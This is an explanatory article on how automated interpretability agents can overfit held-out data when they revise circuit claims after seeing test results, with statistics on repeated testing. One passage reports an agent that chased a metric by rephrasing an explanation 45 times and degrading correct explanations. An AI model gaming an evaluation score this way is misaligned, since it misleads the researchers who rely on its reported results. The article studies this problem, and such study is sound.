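# Holdout reuse and adaptive overfitting by automated interpretability agents

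## Circuit claims, intervention tests and held-out data

An interpretability agent is a language model that designs and runs experiments on another model and writes an explanation of how that model works. The explanation may name a circuit, a small part of the model that does a particular job. Researchers usually test the explanation on held-out data, which played no part in forming it. If the agent sees the result, changes the explanation and tests it again on the same data, the explanation can come to fit those data in particular. Its score is then higher than it would be on other data, and this gap is called adaptive overfitting.

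### Circuits and activation patching

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Its components take their input from the residual stream and add their output back to it. An attention head moves information between token positions, while a multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. The model finally gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and the token with the highest logit is its answer. Much of this research uses GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads and one MLP, so the model has 144 heads in total.

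We can draw the model as a graph, with heads and MLPs as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output enters another. A circuit is a subgraph, or a subset of these components and connections, that someone claims carries out a given behaviour. A circuit claim states which components form the circuit and what each does, precisely enough to predict the result of an intervention. In an intervention, the experimenter changes the model's activations (the numbers its components produce) during a run to see how the output changes.

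The best-known circuit claim comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct next word is "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification (IOI), and the model prefers the correct name 99.3% of the time. The proposed circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes. At its core, duplicate-token heads detect that "John" occurs twice, subject-inhibition heads use this information to steer name-mover heads away from "John", and the name-mover heads copy the remaining name to the output.

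Much of the evidence for claims like this comes from activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with the one it had on a different input. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt above and store its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt. Here the second "John" becomes "Mary", so the sentence ends "Mary gave a drink to" and the right answer is now John.
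3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the output of the chosen heads with the values stored in step 1.

If the answer moves from John back towards Mary, those heads carry information that matters to the choice.

Patching can separate two hypotheses only if they predict different results for the chosen pair of prompts. Two researchers might agree that the subject-inhibition heads matter, but one thinks the heads pass on the repeated name and the other thinks they pass on the position where that name first appeared. The pair above changes both, so both researchers predict a flip. The prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" still repeats John, but moves that name to first place. Patching the heads' output from this prompt into the original one can separate the two hypotheses. If the heads pass on the position, the name movers will avoid the first name in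 the original, Mary, and the answer should flip to John. If they pass on the name, the answer should stay the same. Wang and colleagues ran experiments that separated the two signals in this way, and found that the heads carry both, with position having the greater effect. So a claim about what a component does implies a prediction for each pair of prompts, and for some pairs the prediction is that the answer won't flip.

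### Faithfulness and stricter tests

Faithfulness concerns the circuit as a whole. It is how closely the circuit alone, with the rest of the model ablated, reproduces the full model's behaviour. To ablate a component is to overwrite its activation with something uninformative: zero, an average over many prompts, or the value from a corrupted prompt. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, write it as a ratio:

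f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m measures performance, for instance as the difference between the logits of the two candidate answers. C is the circuit, N is the full network, and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. A circuit that matches the full network scores 1, and one that recovers none of its performance scores 0.

Other papers use simpler comparisons. In the IOI work, the circuit's average logit difference is 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so the circuit keeps 87% of it. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, used prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", after which GPT-2 small gives more probability to two-digit endings above 32. They fed the real year to their circuit alone and gave the rest of the model the same prompt with 1701 as the start year. The probability of valid endings minus that of invalid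 ones fell from 81.7 to 72.7 percentage points, so the circuit kept about 89% of the difference.

A circuit with high faithfulness can still differ from the full model in other tests. Wang and colleagues also knocked the same heads out of both the circuit and the full model to see whether the two still behaved alike. They did when the heads were chosen at random or made up a whole class. But when the researchers searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads for which the two differed by as much as 3.09, nearly the whole original effect. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, also warn that changing the ablation method can reverse the ranking of circuit-discovery methods.

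*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turned the informal criteria into statistical tests. Equivalence, independence and minimality describe an ideal circuit. The sufficiency test is more lenient, and the tester can set its difficulty.

- Equivalence: on a random input, the circuit should be about as likely to outscore the full model as the other way round.
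- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should have no statistical relation to the full model's performance.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should change its performance more than removing an irrelevant edge added at random.
- Sufficiency: the circuit should be more faithful than random circuits of a chosen size.

Two circuits that a compiler had built into models met all three ideals. The other four, which came from trained transformers, met them only in part. These were the IOI and greater-than circuits, an induction circuit (which continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text) and a docstring circuit (which predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation).

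| Circuit | Equivalence (share of inputs where the circuit outscored the model) | Independence | Minimality | Sufficiency: beats random circuits at this share of the model's size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | Fail (3%) | Pass | Pass | 30% |
| Docstring | Fail (10%) | Fail | Disputed | 30% |
| IOI | Fail (24%) | Fail | Fail | 90% |
| Greater-than | Fail (7%) | Fail | Fail | 90% |

An equivalent circuit would outscore the model on roughly half of the inputs. The docstring entry is "disputed" because the paper's main text counts that circuit as minimal, while an appendix describes only the induction and compiled circuits as minimal and reports that fewer than half of the docstring circuit's edges stand out from random ones. The caption of the paper's results table explains a tick as a rejected null hypothesis, but the text shows that ticks mark passes. For these three tests the null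 hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal, so a rejection is a failure.

Passing means only that the test found no fault, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss one. The failures are easier to interpret. About half of the edges in the greater-than circuit, and about a fifth of those in the IOI circuit, could be removed without meaningfully reducing faithfulness. Yet all four circuits did far better than chance. Published circuit claims seem to be partly right, so it is important to measure how right they are, using held-out data.

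### Discovery set and holdout set

Anyone who picks heads because they scored well on certain prompts will pick some that scored well by luck. The resulting claim overfits, meaning that it does better on the data used to form it than on new data of the same kind. The standard protection is to split the prompts and interventions before starting into a discovery set, which the agent may use freely while forming its claim, and a holdout set, which is reserved for testing a claim formed without it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, similarly distinguish exploratory patching, used to find a hypothesis, from confirmatory patching, used to check one. They advise small variations between prompts for exploring and a wide range of prompts for confirming.

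Such splits are common in circuit research. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) used 600 prompts for discovery and 200 for testing in each version of its tasks. MIB has a training set, a validation set, a public test set and a private test set that users never see. For the IOI task, the private test set contains names and objects that are absent from the public data.

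A circuit can depend heavily on the prompts used to find it. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, report that a leading automatic discovery method can return a different circuit when given new prompts from the same source, and that rewording the prompts can change the result drastically. In GPT-2 small, sentences that test subject-verb agreement fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no edges. However, Bayat Makou (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found structurally different circuits that performed the same computation, so a different set of edges does not necessarily mean that a claim is wrong. These circuits had a shared core that recovered at least 99% of their performance in all but the smallest models.

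A drop in a circuit's performance on new prompts is therefore better evidence against a claim than a change in its list of edges. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, and the circuit from each variant stayed faithful on the other in only 43 pairs. One circuit in Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, was tested on prompts that list several objects and their boxes, then ask what one box contains. It scored 0.93 when the question was about the first object listed and 0.27 when it was about the eighth.

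No number of extra held-out questions about the first object would have revealed that fall, because a held-out score applies only to the kind of prompt in the holdout set (Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point about patching results in general). Adaptive overfitting is a narrower failure that can occur even when the new prompts are of exactly the same kind as the old ones.

### Two hundred prompt pairs

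Suppose an agent has studied its discovery set and claims that certain heads carry out a task. The holdout set contains 200 prompt pairs. For each pair, the agent uses the claim to predict whether patching those heads (replacing their activations in a run on one prompt with their activations from the other) will flip the model's answer. The claim passes if at least 75% of the predictions, or 150 of 200, are correct. Its true rate, the share of predictions that would be correct over an unlimited number of similar pairs, is 70%, so the claim is fairly accurate but should fail.

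The numbers are invented, but researchers use scores of this form. Mueller and colleagues call theirs interchange intervention accuracy. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, applied one to the published account of the IOI circuit, with 200 prompt pairs for each of three random seeds. In unmodified GPT-2 small, patching the name-mover heads gave the predicted answer 99.5% of the time. For the subject-inhibition heads the figure was 64.5%, against 1% for a control that used heads with no published role. Part of one of the most closely studied claims in the field would miss a 75% mark. (IOI would be a poor task on which to try out an agent, since a model may know the answer already. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a response in which GPT-5 lays out the circuit's classes of heads, while crediting the work to the wrong laboratory.)

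With 200 pairs, chance typically moves the score by about three percentage points in either direction, so a claim with a true rate of 70% will usually fail its first test. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) describe the normal course of such research: break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do, test them, and if they fail, improve the hypotheses or the way of dividing up the network. Revising after a failure is good scientific practice, but the agent now knows something about these 200 pairs, and it uses that knowledge when it adds a head or changes a head's supposed role. When it tests the new claim on the same pairs, they are no longer a proper holdout set for that claim, because the agent used their results to form it.

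Researchers already use held-out data to choose the size of their circuits. According to Rai and colleagues, they generally rank edges by importance and keep the smallest set that reaches a target faithfulness, usually at least 80%, on the held-out prompts. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, used 500 examples for discovery and the remaining ones to choose the circuit's size, with a threshold of 0.85. An agent can use held-out results to change any part of its claim, not only the circuit's size, for as many rounds as its budget allows. If the agent's score reaches 76% after several rounds, that figure alone doesn't show whether the claim has improved or has only come to fit these 200 pairs.

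## How test results enter an agent's next hypothesis

A rise to 76% is weaker evidence of a better claim if the agent saw every wrong prediction between rounds, because it could adjust the claim to fit each one. Seeing only the word "fail" would have taught it little about the 200 pairs. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, interpretability agents can use methods such as circuit discovery and model editing as tools, choosing each call as they work. The published systems differ in what those calls return and in who decides whether a hypothesis has passed.

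### HYVE

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built an agent called HYVE (for "hypothesize, validate, explain"). The researchers give it a circuit that someone has already located, and it works out what each component does, one component at a time:

1. Observe. The agent writes code to inspect the component's attention pattern or activations, runs it and sums up the output in words. It may not intervene at this stage.
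2. Hypothesise. The agent proposes a role for the component. It works from its observation, some examples of the model's inputs and outputs, and any hypotheses it has already refuted.
3. Validate. The agent designs an intervention, writes down the result it expects, runs the code and decides between "support" and "refute". Its instructions tell it to prefer "refute" if the result is ambiguous.

If the result is "support", HYVE keeps the validated role in its context and moves to the next component. If the result is "refute", it returns to step 2. The agent must name the part of the hypothesis that the result contradicted, and the next prompt includes an instruction to address why its earlier hypotheses failed. The agent has three rounds per component. If no hypothesis survives, HYVE keeps the last one as a tentative explanation.

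The loop worked well on a circuit in Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model, that adds three numbers, A + B + C. HYVE, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, saw that one head in layer 16 attends mainly to C and proposed that the head is a main route for C. Ablating the head should then have reduced accuracy, but accuracy stayed the same. After this failed test, the agent proposed that the head is a backup that matters only when two other heads are missing. It tested the new claim with a different experiment, ablating all three heads together, and kept the claim when accuracy fell further. The researchers' own experiments support this claim. With the other two heads suppressed, ablating this one reduced accuracy from 41% to 12%.

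Such checks are laborious because natural models come without an answer key. Khan and colleagues therefore built a benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, from 84 small transformers whose circuits contain 163 components in total. Each transformer started as a short program for a task such as counting or sorting. A compiler turned the program into a transformer, and further training made its weights look more natural while preserving the circuit, so the researchers know what every component does. For each component, the agent picks one of five role tags and describes the role in a sentence. It also states the task the whole circuit performs. Two language models score the descriptions against the answer key, and the benchmark uses the lower score.

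The table gives the results for the four language models that ran HYVE. The figures in brackets come from a version without validation, in which the first hypothesis goes straight into the final explanation.

| Model running HYVE | Correct role tags | Role descriptions (0 to 1) | Correct task descriptions | Soundness of validation plans (0 to 2) | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
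| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% (73%) | 0.58 (0.51) | 75% (65%) | 1.24 | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% (69%) | 0.59 (0.53) | 83% (69%) | 1.41 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% (70%) | 0.46 (0.45) | 63% (60%) | 1.71 | 52% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% (68%) | 0.25 (0.24) | 25% (24%) | 0.71 | 62% |

Validation improved 11 of the 12 scores. Some gains are too small to mean much. GPT-5.4 gained three points on task descriptions, but its score on a 31-task subset had a standard deviation of four points between runs. Gemini's 14-point gain is well beyond its variation of one point. HYVE never saw the answer key, so it can't have gained by fitting it. A test that supports the first hypothesis leaves it unchanged, so most of the improvement presumably came from revisions. This is good evidence that an agent can learn something true from a failed test.

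The tests were often weak. Two people rated the validation plans for 17 components, giving 2 to a plan that tests the hypothesis directly, 1 to an incomplete or indirect one and 0 to one that doesn't test it. They agreed only loosely, so small differences between the averages aren't informative. One plan concerned a head that helps to compute what fraction of the letters so far are x. The agent proposed to ablate the head and see whether the output changed. The raters gave this a 1, because the output should change whether the head averages over all earlier positions or looks mainly at the x's. The head actually averages over all earlier positions, and one of the agents' final descriptions got this wrong. Khan and colleagues report how many hypotheses passed and how accurate the final explanations were, but not how many passing hypotheses were wrong.

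The models also ranked differently on the Llama circuit than on the benchmark. Human raters judged eight of the ten role descriptions correct when Claude ran HYVE, six when GPT-5.4 ran it, and one when Gemini ran it. Gemini often treated mere correlation with the answer as causation.

An agent without HYVE's fixed steps may not test its hypothesis at all. The researchers gave 31 benchmark tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, using the same Claude model as HYVE. It ran a causal intervention in only 15 cases, relied on observation alone in 12, and guessed the task from the examples without loading the model in 4. It still named the task correctly as often as HYVE did, in 77% of cases, though it did worse on the individual components. A correct task description is therefore poor evidence that the agent tested anything, and a reader would have to check the record of the run.

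### An agent that reads raw tool output

HYVE reduces each failed test to a refuted claim and a reason. The circuit agent that Tal Haklay and colleagues built for *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* passes on far more detail. It runs on Claude Opus 4.1 and starts with a known circuit, 20 prompts for the circuit's task and some ready-made results for ten of them. In each iteration, the agent reads the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses and requests experiments to tell them apart. A separate program runs the experiments and returns how strongly a head attends to each token, which next tokens a component promotes, and how patching changes the probability of each answer. On average, the agent used 4.5 iterations and 14.2 tool calls per component. The agent itself decides when it has proved a hypothesis and can stop.

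In one published run, an agent studied a name-mover head in the IOI circuit. In the first results, the head attended strongly to the recipient's name, with weights of 0.81 to 0.87. The agent proposed five explanations, ranging from a head specialised in acts of giving to a simple rule about word position. It then wrote new sentences to distinguish between them, using other verbs ("Sarah talked to"), the names in reverse order, or three people instead of two. It finally concluded that the head picks out human recipients after an action verb and "to", and doesn't work for companies or celestial bodies. In the published account of such heads, they attend to the recipient's name and copy it, with none of these extra conditions. The conditions may be real discoveries, or they may describe only the few sentences the agent tried. Finding out would require testing them on sentences it has not yet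 tried.

The instructions tell the agent to test its hypotheses on new prompts as well as the given ones, but the results on the new prompts also go back to the agent and shape its next hypothesis in the same way.

All this feedback did not reliably improve the explanations. Haklay and colleagues compared the agent with a one-shot baseline, in which the same model reads a fixed set of tool outputs once and writes its answer. GPT-5 compared both systems' explanations with those published by human researchers, and the two systems did about equally well across six tasks. A separate measure, which doesn't depend on published explanations, gave a similar result. The researchers swapped weights between pairs of heads to see which were interchangeable, then checked whether each system had grouped those heads together. On a scale from −1 to 1, the agent's average was higher than the baseline's on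 two tasks (for example, 0.03 against −0.08 on IOI in GPT-2 small) and lower on three (for example, −0.13 against −0.09 on a task about objects in boxes).

Experimental results do influence the agent's explanations, even though Claude can recite the published IOI circuit from memory. When the researchers mixed the IOI results with randomly shuffled ones, both systems became much less accurate once the shuffled part exceeded 70%. But these experiments give no sign that using the last result to choose the next experiment helped on average. The human explanations used as the standard are imperfect, which may hide some gains. For example, one head in the circuit of another model, Pythia-160M, has the published label "previous-token head", but in 150 passages of ordinary text it put its highest attention on the previous token only 42% of the time.

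### Refining explanations of single features

Several similar agents explain sparse autoencoder features rather than circuits. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable pattern, such as informal French. An explanation of a feature predicts which texts will activate it but doesn't describe how the model's components work together, so evidence from these agents is relevant to claims about circuits only by analogy.

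*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes InterpAgent. For each hypothesis about a feature, the agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, then runs them through the model. It scores the hypothesis on seven metrics, including how well a language model can use the hypothesis to pick out the activating texts and how far apart the activations of the two groups are. The agent then revises the hypothesis to address its weakest scores, with the help of criticism from a language model. By default it stops after three rounds, or earlier if it reaches 80% accuracy on its tests and 85% confidence. When it stops early, it keeps that round's score partly because the score was high.

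In the main experiment, the agent made up to four revisions of a one-shot explanation, and Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ranked all the versions using the seven metrics. A revision came top for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. With four revisions and one original, a revision would come top 80% of the time if all five were equally good and luck decided the ranking. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando present their results as a consistent improvement, but Gemini and Claude are close to that 80% figure (Claude's result rests on just 60 features) and GPT-4o mini is clearly below it. With GPT-4o mini, the original came top for 34% to 39% of features, and no single revision did so for more than 23%.

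Refinement helped with some features. For one feature, the one-shot explanation mentioned "knowledge and understanding" in technology but omitted that the texts were in informal French. The first two revisions corrected this and ranked above all the other explanations, including the third and fourth revisions.

An agent can also apply lessons from one feature to others. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes DAFI, an agent that revises its explanations until they meet every criterion or it stops refining. It saves successful revisions as reusable "skills", which guide its hypotheses and its choice of tests for later features. HYVE similarly carries validated roles from one component to the next, though on a smaller scale. A claim that passed by luck can therefore influence explanations of components that the agent has not yet tested.

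### Who writes the test and who judges it

For comparison, the table below includes one system that is not a language model, MechRL (Khadka, 2026). This policy was trained by trial and error to cut edges from GPT-2 small until only a small, faithful circuit remains. After each cut, it receives the circuit's new faithfulness score on 20 prompt pairs.

| System | What comes back after a test | Who writes the test | Who judges the result during the run | What the system doesn't see |
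|---|---|---|---|---|
| HYVE | Output of its own code, then a verdict with a reason | The agent | The agent | The answer key |
| Circuit agent on Claude Opus 4.1 | Attention weights, favoured tokens, effects of patching | The agent | The agent | GPT-5's verdict on its final explanation |
| InterpAgent | Activations, seven metrics, a critique | The agent | The metrics, some of which use a language model | Nothing described |
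| MechRL | Faithfulness after each cut | The researcher | A fixed formula | Seven of the 19 behaviours, during training |

None of the four papers describes holding back prompts or interventions for a final test of each claim. Khadka held out seven behaviours to test whether the policy works on tasks outside its training. But on those tasks too, the policy receives the faithfulness score as it cuts, and the system makes several attempts and keeps the most faithful one. Everything these systems use while forming a claim belongs to the discovery set. The papers have no holdout score to compare against a true score, so we can't use them to measure how large adaptive overfitting is.

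When the agent writes a new test in each round, it is harder for its claim to fit one fixed set of prompts, as with the backup head in Llama. But the agent can also write a test that its hypothesis is likely to pass even if it is wrong, and then judge the result generously. HYVE's instruction to refute the hypothesis when in doubt guards against generous judging but not against easy tests.

### From one bit to raw activations

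Suppose a researcher sets aside the 200 prompt pairs and lets one of these agents query them. The agent's first claim correctly predicts 141 of the 200 results, nine short of the pass mark. What the agent can do next depends on the form in which it receives this result. The forms below are ordered from least to most revealing.

A pass or fail carries at most one bit of information. After a fail, the agent knows that it got fewer than 150 predictions right, but not which ones were wrong or whether it missed by one or by fifty, so it has to take its next idea from the discovery set. Some safeguards return only a pass or fail because this gives the agent little guidance, though it can still try one idea after another until something passes.

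A score between 0 and 200 carries up to about 7.7 bits, and it lets the agent compare two claims that both fail. Suppose the agent adds an attention head to its claim and keeps it because the score rises to 144. It then drops another head, but puts it back when the score falls to 139. Small changes like these are often due to chance. If adding a head changes nine predictions and six of the new ones are right, the score rises by three. If a coin toss decided whether each of the nine was right, at least six would be right about a quarter of the time.

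Parkhamchuk and Payne saw a score influence an agent's behavior in this way. Their agent explained sparse autoencoder features and could request a score for its explanation at any time. In one run it tested four theories over five rounds, then rephrased its explanation 45 times in pursuit of a 2% gain without investigating further. In several runs it found a correct explanation and then refined it into a worse one. It rarely used a tool for measuring a feature's effect on the model's output, because the results didn't raise the score. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest scorer did better than the agent.

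Part of this was due to a flaw in the scoring. Explanations by human experts, written to meet five quality criteria, averaged 68% against the agent's 82%, because the scorer penalised careful qualifications. New prompts would not have helped, since the same scorer would have rewarded the same style. Selecting circuits for faithfulness can fail in a similar way. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size from the same automatic discovery method and found cases where the more faithful circuit behaved worse on held-out data. In those cases, an agent that always keeps the higher-scoring circuit would have discarded the better one. Adaptive overfitting is a separate problem that would remain even with a perfect metric.

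Per-prompt results carry up to 200 bits, because the agent sees whether each prediction was right. It can then look for something the 59 failures have in common. Suppose the prompts mention various places and objects, and 120 of these words occur in exactly three pairs each. Even if the words have nothing to do with the failures, the chance that all three pairs with a given word failed is about 2.5%, so we should expect about three such words. The agent can add three exceptions to its claim ("the heads do the opposite when the sentence mentions a harbour"), which turns nine wrong predictions into right ones and raises the score to exactly 150, so the claim passes. On new pairs, however, each exception reverses predictions that would have been right 70% of the time, so the true rate drops from 70% to about 68%. A human reviewer would probably reject the harbour exception, but an agent may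 well find a more plausible condition that picks out the same nine pairs.

Raw activations reveal the most. In GPT-2 small, the residual stream at a single token holds 768 numbers. Because there are only 200 prompts, a weighted sum of these numbers with a cut-off can almost always separate the 59 failures from the 141 successes, whatever caused the failures. An agent that added this rule to its claim would score 200 out of 200 without learning anything about the circuit.

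The same details can also lead to a real repair. The 59 failures might all have the two names in the same order, or the activations might show another head taking over when the agent patches the first. The agent couldn't learn either from a bare "fail". It can safely see this much detail about its discovery set. It may write the same kind of exceptions there for three unlucky words, but if it did so before seeing any results from the 200 holdout pairs, those exceptions would probably lower its holdout score.

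## Why repeated testing inflates a circuit's score

When an agent's score on the 200 holdout pairs rises from 141 to 150, luck may explain some or all of the increase. How much depends on how many claims the agent tested and whether it used earlier scores to choose later claims. To isolate the effect of luck, the calculations below assume that every claim has a true rate of 70%. The pass mark is still 150 out of 200, or 75%, so any claim that passes does so by luck.

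### One test

Each of the 200 predictions has a 70% chance of being right, so on average 140 are right, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 6.5. As a share of 200, that is a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. The pass mark is about one and a half standard errors above 70%, so the claim passes roughly 7% of the time.

Four times as many pairs would halve the standard error, and the same claim would then pass only about once in a thousand tests. A single test with 200 pairs is imprecise but unbiased, because the average score over many holdout sets would be exactly 70%.

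### Twenty claims written in advance

Suppose the agent writes 20 claims before it tests any of them. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that all 20 fail is 0.93^20, or about 23%, so at least one claim passes about three times in four, although none should. The best of the 20 scores will be about 76% on average. Each score is still unbiased on its own, but picking the highest tends to select a claim whose score was raised by chance.

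| Claims tested (all with a true rate of 70%) | Chance that at least one passes | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 70% |
| 5 | 30% | 74% |
| 20 | 76% | 76% |
| 100 | over 99% | 78% |
| 1,000 | almost certain | 80% |

The best score rises slowly, and a standard piece of statistics explains why. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a paper about leaderboards for machine-learning competitions, set it out as follows. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that one fixed claim's score on n pairs is more than ε away from its true rate. The union bound adds up this chance for all k claims, because the probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities:

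P(some score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k · exp(−2ε²n)

If we want this chance to be at most 5%, we can solve for the margin:

ε = √(ln(40k) / 2n)

With 200 pairs, the margin is 9.6 points for one claim, 12.9 points for 20 claims and 16.3 points for 1,000. These margins are wider than the typical errors in the table because they must hold for all the scores at once. They grow with √(log k / n), so testing 1,000 claims instead of 20 adds only 3.4 points.

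The Bonferroni correction applies the same reasoning to the pass mark. If the agent is to test 20 claims and we accept a 5% risk that any of them passes by luck, each claim may have at most a 0.25% chance of doing so. A claim with a true rate of 70% has less than that chance of getting at least 159 predictions right, so the pass mark rises from 75% to 79.5%. (Shi and colleagues also corrected for multiple testing in their tests of published circuits.) The higher mark also makes good claims more likely to fail. A claim with a true rate of 80% would pass the old mark about 97% of the time but the new one only about 60%. If someone will pick the winner from all the claims tested on these pairs, the count has to include every one of them, even those the agent abandoned and those that came from other agents.

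The calculations so far assumed that the claims' errors were unrelated. In practice, an agent's claims often share most of their heads, so they make the same predictions on most pairs and tend to be right by chance on the same ones. If any two of the 20 claims disagree on only about eight of the 200 pairs, their scores have a correlation of 0.9. The average best score is then about 72% instead of 76%, and the chance that at least one claim passes drops from 76% to about 18%. The Bonferroni correction is then stricter than necessary, because it treats 20 near-copies as 20 separate chances. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) offers a remedy, which *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (Rogers, Srebro and colleagues, 2020) describes as an improved union bound for queries that overlap heavily.

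### When later claims depend on earlier scores

The union bound has one term for every claim the agent might test. If the agent lists its 20 claims in advance, there are 20 terms. If it revises its claims after seeing scores, we also have to count the claims it would have tested if the scores had been different.

The number of claims an agent could end up testing depends on the feedback it receives. If it receives only "pass" or "fail" and stops at the first pass, its second claim is whatever it would try after one fail, its third is whatever it would try after two, and so on. Someone who knew the agent's program and its random choices could list all the claims before the first test, so the correction for 20 claims still works.

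An agent that sees its score after each test can use it to choose the next claim. The first score has 201 possible values, from 0 to 200, and each could lead to a different second claim. After 20 scores, the agent might test any of up to 201²⁰, or about 10⁴⁶, claims next. It tests only one, but the holdout data helped to choose it. Putting 10⁴⁶ into the formula in place of 20 widens the margin from 13 points to 52, which is too wide to be a useful guarantee.

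Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that if the earlier answers fit into b bits, the next analysis can be up to 2ᵇ times as likely to mislead as it would be on fresh data. The number of bits grows in proportion to the number of scores, k, so the margin of error grows roughly with √k, rather than with √(log k) as it does when the tests are chosen in advance.

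The error can also depend on how many rounds of queries the agent makes. In *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2024) call a series of queries r-round adaptive if it splits into r batches, with no query depending on another in the same batch. Earlier work they review showed that with one batch, the largest error among k queries on a sample of size n grows with √(log k / n). With two or more, it can grow with √(k / n). Both rates are the best possible up to a constant factor, so one extra round is enough to cause the jump.

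The difference between fixed and adaptive queries matters most when choosing the size of a holdout set. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) reports that the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows with log k if the analyst fixes all k queries in advance. If the analyst instead chooses the queries adaptively and receives exact averages, the number grows in proportion to k, so doubling the queries can require twice as much data.

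These rates assume that the answers are rounded. Liu and colleagues note that with unlimited precision, two queries may be enough to produce an unbounded error, because the first answer can encode the whole dataset. For example, an agent might ask for a weighted score in which the first pair counts 1, the second 2, the third 4, and so on. It could then work out from the total exactly which of its 200 predictions were right. A measure such as faithfulness, which can take any value, should therefore be rounded to a few digits before the agent sees it.

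Adaptively choosing claims does no extra harm if the holdout set is large enough to give accurate scores for every claim the agent could make, as Dwork and colleagues point out. Suppose a claim consists only of a list of three attention heads in GPT-2 small, and a fixed rule turns the list into predictions. There are 487,344 such lists. By the union bound, about 3,400 pairs would keep all their scores within five points of the truth, with 95% confidence. If the lists could be any length, there would be 2¹⁴⁴ of them, and we would need about 21,000 pairs. But real circuit claims also describe in words what each head does, and the agent can add conditions such as the harbour exception, so nobody can list all the possible claims in advance.

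### A high score from random guesses

The loss of a guarantee doesn't prove that scores will actually be wrong. The following construction does, because it produces a high score from rules that contain no information at all:

1. Write k rules that predict "flip" or "no flip" essentially at random, for example according to whether the prompt has an even number of letters. Each rule is right on 50% of new pairs.
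2. Query the holdout set for the score of each rule.
3. If a rule scored below half, reverse all its predictions.
4. Combine the k rules by majority vote, with a coin toss for ties.

On 200 holdout pairs, a random rule's score has a standard deviation of 3.5 points around 50%. Its average distance from 50% is 0.4/√n for n pairs, or 2.8 points here. After step 3, every rule scores at least 50%, so rules are correct on about 52.8% of the holdout pairs on average.

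An advantage of 2.8 points is small, but the vote adds up the advantages of all the rules. On any one holdout pair, the number of correct votes exceeds k/2 by 0.4k/√n on average. The random variation in that number has a standard deviation of only √k/2. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.8√(k/n), so the majority is right with a probability of about

Φ(0.8 √(k/n))

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than x standard deviations above its mean. With 50 rules and 200 pairs, this is Φ(0.4), or about 65%. On new pairs the vote is still right only half the time, since reversing a random rule leaves it random.

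The table compares the vote with simply reporting the best-scoring rule.

| Random rules queried | Best single rule (holdout score) | Majority vote (holdout score) | Either one on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | 57% | 50% |
| 50 | 58% | 65% | 50% |
| 100 | 59% | 71% | 50% |
| 200 | 60% | 79% | 50% |

After about 143 queries, the vote reaches 75% on average. A vote made of coin tosses would then have an even chance of passing a test that a claim with a true rate of 70% usually fails.

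Blum and Hardt used a version of this construction that discards the low-scoring rules instead of reversing them, so it needs about twice as many queries for the same effect. They proved that its advantage over guessing is on the order of √(k/n), and tried it on a simulated competition with 12,000 random labels. The leaderboard used 4,000 of these labels and reported scores to five decimal places. As the number of submissions grew, the combined entry's leaderboard score moved further from 50%, while its score on the other 8,000 labels stayed close to 50%.

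All the rules can go to the holdout set in a single batch, since none depends on another's score. Only the final vote uses the scores. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) observe in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that their own, more efficient version is adaptive only in this weak sense. The final vote is the extra round that lets the error grow with √(k / n).

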